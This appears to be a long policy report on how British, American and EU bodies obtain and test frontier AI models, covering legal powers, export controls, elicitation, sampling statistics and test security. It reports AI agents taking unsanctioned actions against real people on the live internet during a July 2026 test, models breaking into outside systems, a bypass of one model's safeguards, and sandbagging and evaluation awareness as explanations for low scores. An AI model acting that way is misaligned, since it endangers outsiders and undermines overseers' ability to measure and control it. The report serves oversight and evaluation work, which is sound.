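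Under the general terms in NIST's announcement, CAISI may evaluate models before release and continue assessing them afterwards, and the two sides share information and do research together. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a developer that signs with CAISI may also be giving them access to its model. One aim is "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix any problems. The announcement does not specify a number of days for access, guarantee a particular version of a model, or set out any consequence for a developer that withholds a model.

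CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is good evidence that developers hand models over without a law requiring it. However, the total combines tests before and after release, so it does not show how often CAISI got a model before release or how long it had to test one. It also does not show how often developers refused.

The agreements also leave out some developers. CAISI's five announced partners do not include the American companies Meta and Nvidia or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all of which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, lists as developing frontier models. CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's consent, as it did with DeepSeek, but only after the model is released.

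### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began to take more interest in who tested such models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which put security agencies in charge of a new testing system. The Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the country's signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), had 60 days to design it. They had to consult the Department of Commerce, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

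The system has two parts. The first is a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The agencies use them to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are above it. The order calls these "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

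The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, not when it releases it to the public. If the partners got the model two weeks before everyone else, the government could have it for as much as 44 days before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by handing over its model only three days before the partners got it. The full 30 days would be long enough for the EU code's 20 business days.

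The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave serious help with biological weapons would not qualify. CAISI could still test it under an agreement. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the system will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the developer's own attempts to break it, and the answers would help evaluators.

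The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order anyway. The order invokes no statute that would allow one, and the article predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one without statutory authority.

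The agencies finished roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also gave no details of the framework, which the administration has not published. Companies were to discuss the framework at the White House the next day.

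### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The government had meanwhile taken a much harsher step. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter.

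The likely trigger was a complaint from another company. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

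The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic could again supply the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days.

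The letter took an established form. Export law lets the Commerce Department "inform" a company privately that a particular export needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often done this to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world.

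Mayer Brown finds the legal basis new in other ways. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, while this letter seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the rules that Lutnick cited concern specific countries, including China and Russia, and nobody had used them to justify a worldwide requirement before.

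One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive overturned. Because Lutnick withdrew the requirement so soon, the courts may never rule on whether he had the power to impose it. That uncertainty probably helps the government, because a developer that receives a similar letter has to weigh losing its main product now against a possible win in court months later.

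The letter controlled who could use models that Anthropic had already released. It did not require Anthropic to give anyone a model to test. It matters to evaluators indirectly, because once a government has shown that it can make a company withdraw a product overnight, the company has a strong reason to agree when officials ask to see the next one.

### Pressure or licensing?

OpenAI also soon received a request. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

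Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government had also taken over choosing who gets the strongest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme for selected partners, and now needed official approval for their partner lists. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said participation was voluntary.

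Critics describe the result as a licensing system that nobody has enacted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, makes this argument. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, develops it in an article for the think tank and in the legal journal Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the government is licensing models, whatever it calls the process, because it now decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. He adds that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

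The administration can point to its order, which disclaims licensing and lets developers choose whether to participate. OpenAI gave this position some support when it called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

The evidence of pressure is strong. OpenAI gave up a planned launch at the government's request, two weeks after a competitor lost its best models. The evidence for a licensing system is weaker, because a licence normally comes with known criteria, a formal application and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing for this reason, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to specify when a president may restrict a model, with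 public disclosure and court review.

It is also hard to say how much the Anthropic case shows about what happens to a company that refuses a test. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Department of War, which designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. If so, another developer might refuse a request with much less trouble. Few companies will want to take that risk, and their reluctance gives officials more access than the order itself can guarantee.

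### What the EU can demand

The AI Act sets out in advance what a developer must do and what it risks by refusing. Christoph explains that the AI Office could only engage with developers informally until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Developers of models placed on the market since August 2025 already had legal duties before then, but the Office could not enforce them. A late set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), did not move the date for general-purpose models.

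Three articles of the Act govern the Commission's demands. Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they are complying. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. The published terms of CAISI's agreements include no penalty for misleading answers, and a government evaluator working by agreement may have no way of knowing that an answer was misleading.

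Article 92 covers tests of the model itself. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, can prompt a test. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run it, which might partly make up for the Office's shortage of technical staff. If a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion refused access, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million.

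Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to fix it, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. AISI and CAISI do not have the power to make such offers binding.

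The AI Office seems in no hurry to use these powers. On its help site for the AI Act, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. No formal demand for access to a model appears to have become public by early December 2026. So far, developers probably experience the EU's route much like the British one, except that both sides know the Commission could formally demand access.

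The powers are also less suited to testing before release. None of the three articles requires a developer to hand over a model by a set date before launch, and Article 92 works better for investigations than for routine checks. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU, which leaves the Commission little power over it.

The Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, fills part of this gap. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the independent testing if its model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office receives the evaluators' reports with the company's own account of the model, so it gets outside evidence without having to test anything,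 but it does not get the model. A developer that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

### How AISI lost access in September 2026

AISI had no legal power or executive order to support it when its access failed. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Narayan had praised Britain's near-complete access four weeks earlier.

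Early coverage attributed the decision to Anthropic, and some people saw a "protectionist" trend among American developers. This was plausible, because in the same week AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. If OpenAI could share such a model with the British government, Anthropic presumably had some choice. But Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

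On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) collects reports that AISI would not get special access to these models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

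*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason a senior American official gave Politico. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This had been the policy for "every new frontier model", the official said, "because they're American companies". The aim is reasonable if a model can find serious flaws in software, since every additional user is another possible source of a leak. But the policy is hard to reconcile with the case of Astra, unless the American review of that model ended before AISI began its tests.

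The sources do not establish who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House request so far, which suggests that the company was following the government's wishes rather than its own. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

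On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the news to the Telegraph alone. Neither the White House nor the companies had responded to Reuters. One newspaper's report is thin evidence on its own, but the Cabinet Office said on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, which supports it.

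Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without new models matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap may have been longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. Forty days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Goodwill from the developers was not enough in this case. Both companies had publicly praised AISI's work, but they still had reason to do what the White House asked. The request was not an order, but a letter like the one in June could have turned it into a legal ban in September. The June letter would have barred most of AISI's testers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without the Commerce Department's permission, because they are foreign nationals under American law.

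A British law on access would help against an unwilling company, but it might not help much if the American government objected. Suppose Parliament passes the inspection clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and AISI demands a new model from a developer in California. If the Commerce Department then requires a licence to share it with foreigners, the company has to break one country's law or the other's. It would probably obey the American one, since its headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States and the June letter threatened criminal penalties. The European Commission could run into the same conflict with a demand under Article 92, and the company might see a fine of 3% of turnover as the lesser risk.

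Britain got its access back through diplomacy. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that ministers were then preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner listed among his open questions whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access again even if neither the British government nor the companies change their policies.

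## Designing and running the tests

Once a government evaluator has obtained a model, it must turn a general worry, such as an AI attack on a company's network, into tests that give usable results. It chooses which harm to test for, writes tasks that represent it, sets a baseline, gets the best performance it can from the model, runs the tests and scores them. The government and the developer know different things at each step, so each can improve the other's work. But the developer has a stake in the result, so there are some decisions it should not make.

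| Step | What the government knows best | What the developer knows best | What the developer should not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harm | Classified intelligence about attackers and their methods | Misuse on its own service, and abilities that surprised its staff | Which harms to test and which to leave out |
| Writing tasks | How victims build and defend their systems | Which exercises were in the training data | The final tasks, which it should not see in advance |
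| Setting a baseline | How skilled real attackers are | How earlier models did on similar tests | Which people or models to compare with |
| Eliciting | Tools and tricks that real attackers use | Prompts and tools that suit the model, and its known weaknesses | When the testers have tried hard enough |
| Running | How much time and money an attacker would spend | The model's speed and cost, and faults in the service | The number and length of attempts, and which runs to discard |
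| Scoring | How much damage a partial success could do | Whether a technical fault explains an odd result | The pass mark, and whether a result is alarming |

The developer can advise on everything in the last column, but the evaluator should make those decisions itself and write them down before testing starts, when neither side knows which choice would favour the model.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

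UK AISI starts with risk modelling, working out the steps by which a model's ability could lead to real damage. AISI argues that evaluators cannot turn a score into an assessment of risk without it. The work often needs highly sensitive information about attackers. In answer to a parliamentary question about whether this modelling is adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to AISI's work with the national security community, government experts and companies.

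Governments publish some of what they know about threats. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered it highly likely that AI tools would help a wider range of state and non-state attackers break into computer systems. An evaluator who accepts that forecast has to test how much a model helps attackers of modest skill, as well as whether it can outperform experts.

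The details of the test depend on which attacker the evaluators are concerned about. For a beginner, they should use prompts a beginner would write, which AISI suggests taking from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. For a well-funded criminal group, they should write expert prompts and build better tools. They also need to cover every step leading to the harm. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area gives little reassurance about the others.

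Evaluators cannot test some harms directly. Nobody should ask a model to help make a real biological weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills, and experts in the field have to check that success on those tasks would carry over to the real one. Hacking is easier to simulate. The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. A cyber range simulates a whole network. UK AISI says that one of its ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes an attacker 32 steps to complete.

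In both formats, someone has built in a solution. Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations, instead uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Tests of this kind are closer to a real attack, but a failure is harder to interpret because the testers may not know whether a solution exists.

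RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that capture-the-flag tasks may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another, and that tests need defenders who respond to an attack. A model that breaks into an unguarded network might set off alarms within minutes on a guarded one. AISI's ranges have had no defenders, so their results probably overstate what a model could do against a well-protected company.

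In many kinds of misuse, a person carries out the harm and the model only assists. Evaluators can test for this with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design, but AISI values them because they show what level of model ability should cause concern. Cheaper automated tests can then check whether later models have reached that level.

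### Baselines

A score of 60% means little without a comparison, so an evaluator can give the same tasks to people or to earlier models. Using earlier models is much cheaper and quickly reveals a jump in ability, but it does not show whether the new level is dangerous. If the testers also spend weeks finding good prompts for the new model but reuse old results for its predecessor, some of the apparent progress will come from the better prompts.

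Human baselines need just as much care, because the result depends on how skilled the people are, whether they may use the internet, how long they get and whether they have any reason to try hard. Good experts are also expensive, so evaluators often estimate how long a task would take them instead of timing them. UK AISI's published estimates for The Last Ones differ, with 14 hours of expert work in one account and roughly 20 in another.

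If the developer chose the baseline, it could compare each model with the one it released a few months earlier. Each change might then look small, even if the total change over two years was very large. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping at least one fixed comparison, such as the time a professional would need for the same task.

### How elicitation works

AISI's list of elicitation methods begins with prompting. Testers rewrite the instructions, add worked examples or ask the model to plan before it acts. They also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how predictable the model's choice of words is. Raising the temperature a little may help the model find an unusual route into a network, but raising it too far may lead to more mistakes.

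Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it work as an agent. It might give the model a command line, return the output of each command, keep notes, and help it recover from errors. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so for its longest tests AISI used a compaction tool, which lets a model keep track of more of its earlier work within that limit.

Testers can also fine-tune the model on examples from the field they are testing. If the model refuses tasks, they can try to break its safeguards, though they don't need to if they have a version with reduced safeguards. They can also let the model work longer on a task or attempt it again.

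The developer usually has an advantage in designing and running these tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI tested its model's ability to find unknown software flaws. OpenAI gave the model source code and standard research tools, and ran it through Codex, its own coding agent. The model had web access and could use up to 64 subagents to work on parts of a problem. Experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. A test with a plain prompt and one simple agent would represent a much weaker attacker.

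Too much tailoring can make a score too high. If testers try fifty prompts on the same twenty tasks and report the best result, that result may be due to luck or to hints in the prompt that fit only those tasks. AISI's testers therefore choose their prompts and tools on a practice set, then measure the model on separate tasks.

Several experiments have measured how much weak elicitation can understate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with Irregular, of models released before and during November 2025. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, much more than evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model can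 be too low for a newer one.

On AISI's ranges, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can do the same without special skill by paying for more tokens. The 10 million tokens per attempt in the request for Model X would therefore be too few for hard tasks.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises research by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which found a larger effect with a different measure. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The original limit was two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The rerun also gave the model a second chance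 at each failed task, so the larger token budget may not explain the whole increase. Even so, if a government had decided to act once a model could do eight-hour tasks, the first test would have wrongly shown the model to be below that threshold.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, which left no obvious place to stop. Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is very small, because the model rarely succeeds, and rises again when the budget is very large, because the testers keep paying for attempts that went wrong hours ago. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a criminal who wants value for money, but a hostile state might pay far more for one important target.

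These findings concern hacking, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not help with every kind of software task. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffolding and how much from the model. More effort may not help if a model underperforms on purpose.

### How many attempts are enough

The arithmetic behind the request for Model X works for any success rate *p*: the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, a test with 30 attempts has about a 55% chance of missing the ability (0.98³⁰), while a test with 150 attempts has about a 5% chance.

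The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. If all 30 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, or about 9.5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of missing a 2% success rate | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
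|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

AISI has typically run each model ten times on a range. This is enough to show that a model usually succeeds, but a model that succeeds one time in four could still fail all ten runs. Even a 2% success rate can matter. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so at that rate an attacker would need about 50 attempts, or $500, per success. Against a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

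Testers need a wide range of tasks, even if they run each one many times. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's results on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% within four. Some tasks were evidently easy for the model and others almost impossible, and testers would learn little about its range of abilities from thirty attempts at an impossible one.

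The attempts also have to be independent. RAND observed one model build on progress another model had made in the same target system, which saved time and money. If testers don't restore the target after each run, they could credit one model with another's work.

An evaluator can do any of this only if time and query limits allow it. An evaluator running 20 tasks, with 150 attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would need permission to use 150 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the request for Model X. At $10 an attempt, this would cost about $30,000, which a government can afford. The developer's limits on use and the time available may be bigger obstacles. If each attempt took a little over five hours, a team that could run only one at a time would finish about 31 in a week, and 150 attempts at a single task would take 33 days.

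To save time, AISI initially planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run and up to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of work with better elicitation and some expert attacks. A large jump would justify several weeks of work, perhaps including an uplift study. The plan is weakest at the first stage, where a false negative would end the investigation before anyone looked closely. When access lasts only a few days, the evaluator may not get past that stage.

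### Where to run the tests

Where a government tests a model affects who can see the tests, who can steal the model and what the testers can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the security risks of giving private evaluators access to closed models. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The paper does not cover government bodies or rank locations, but its categories of risk suggest how four locations would compare for a government.

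| Place | Secrecy of the government's tests | Risk of leaking the model | Freedom to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface (API) | Low, unless the developer switches off its logs | Low for the weights, though someone could copy abilities through mass querying | Good for work with the evaluator's own tools, but only with functions the developer offers |
| Developer's premises | Low to moderate, since the developer controls the building and probably the equipment | Low | Deep access is possible, on the developer's terms |
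| Government facility | High | Highest if the weights leave the developer | Greatest, if the government has the hardware and engineers |
| Secure computing enclave | High in principle | Low in principle | Limited to what both sides have approved and the enclave can run |

A secure computing enclave keeps code and data encrypted even from the operator of the machine. The developer can load its model and the government can load its tests, and only the agreed results come out. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights, along with "no-export" environments that testers cannot copy files from. They also warn that an attacker may use indirect signs, known as side channels, to extract secrets from the machines that run a model. A test with a large practice network and an agent that works for hours would probably be hard to run in an enclave.

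The study rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. It rates ordinary querying and access to test results as the lowest risk overall, but rates the risk of accidental exposure as high for test results.

The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend suit a private contractor better than a government. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls and want developers and testers to share the logging and review of test sessions. A government that agreed to this could reveal its classified scenarios to the developer. The developer might also learn which tasks to prepare its next model for. The EU's power to have logging switched off deals with this problem. AISI and CAISI would have to negotiate for the same protection, and could offer to keep their own logs in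 case of a dispute.

A model moved to a government facility can still leak, because its security there depends on the government. UK AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for faults and found misconfigurations. It then improved its security, but a developer could reasonably ask for evidence of such checks before sending any weights.

For most hacking tests, a sensible compromise is to leave the weights with the developer, run the practice network on government machines and have the developer switch off its logs. The case for using a government facility or an enclave is stronger when tests use secret knowledge of weapons.

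### The incident of July 2026

Running a test also risks harming people outside it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across two ranges. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

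The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked; such a system would have let it step in sooner.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters, both common practices in frontier AI evaluations. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the task description made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone. Good elicitation conflicted with safe testing, because giving a model hard tasks, plenty of time and few restrictions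 reveals more of what it can do but also lets it do more damage.

AISI is now building tighter network controls into its ranges, and its testers will have to justify any internet access. It is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR.

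Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and the similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is awkward for AISI, which advises others on safety, although it published its mistakes in some detail. The new controls may also affect results, because an agent that cannot download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed. Testers can give the agent a local library of tools, but OpenAI's models got online through software of that kind, so the library needs protection too.

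### Scoring, and a series of tests over time

A capture-the-flag task is easy to score, because the model either finds the hidden text or does not. For open-ended questions, AISI has experts write a marking guide, uses a language model to apply it, and compares the marks with those of human experts. For long attacks, testers can count the steps completed. Given 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, GPT-4o (from August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (from February 2026) averaged 9.8. Counting only complete attacks could have hidden most of this progress.

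The best-known series of results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

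AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length doubled every eight months, which means it nearly tripled each year. By February 2026 the estimate, counting from late 2024, was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

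Officials have quoted different versions of this figure. Narayan's statement of 7 September gives a doubling every five months since late 2024, which matches AISI's 4.7 months after rounding, and puts the most recent models well above the trend. A UK government letter to business leaders in April 2026 gives four months. The letter drew on recent tests that included Mythos, which probably explains the faster rate.

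Leaving out any single model from before Mythos keeps the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus, using different tasks and a 50% success rate, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and METR's data on general software tasks imply 4.2 months. These figures don't measure how fast the danger to a well-defended company is growing, but they suggest that the rapid progress is not just a quirk of AISI's tests.

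The series is a much weaker measure of the most a model can do. AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare old and new models, and says this understates their ability. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a task length. A model twice as good would get almost the same score, because the tasks are not hard enough. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

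AISI therefore needed harder tests. The ranges stayed hard enough for only a little longer. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, the first time any model had finished both. With so few attempts, the second result could have come from a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, reports results for the institute's hardest cyber range so far. AISI built its newer ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It gave Zero Energy stronger security controls and did not deliberately plant a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models, with their hacking safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026),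 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate on this range at about 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was defending the network. The 78% bound accounts for chance but not for these two advantages, which more runs on the same setup would not correct.

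## Interpreting the results

Several explanations can fit the same test score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, evaluators can report that result for those test conditions with little further support, but to conclude that the model is bad at hacking, they must rule out everything else that could have kept the score down. Sometimes only the developer has the evidence to do that.

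### Why a score may be low

| Explanation | Evidence that separates it from the others | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | The score stays low with better prompts, more tokens and further training on correct examples | The evaluator, if the developer allows fine-tuning |
| Weak elicitation | The score rises with better tools or a bigger budget, or the developer got more out of the model | The evaluator can try again, but only the developer knows its own best result |
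| Refusal | The model declines or a filter blocks it, and the score rises with safeguards off | The evaluator sees refusals, and the developer holds the filters' decisions |
| A broken test | Experts cannot solve the task either, or unrelated models all stop at the same point | The evaluator, except for faults in the developer's service |
| Evaluation awareness | The model's reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour changes when the task looks more like real use | Mostly the developer, which controls the raw chain of thought, the model's internals and records of real use |
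| Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) | The reasoning contains a plan to fail, or the score leaps after training on very few correct examples | The developer controls the chain of thought and fine-tuning, and it alone knows how it trained the model |

Evaluators should check early whether a test is broken, because they rarely need the developer's help to do so. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face, asks a model to exploit a specified flaw in a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Even a perfect model that followed the rules would therefore score only 60% to 70%, and a model that scored 50% would have solved 71% to 83% of the solvable tasks.

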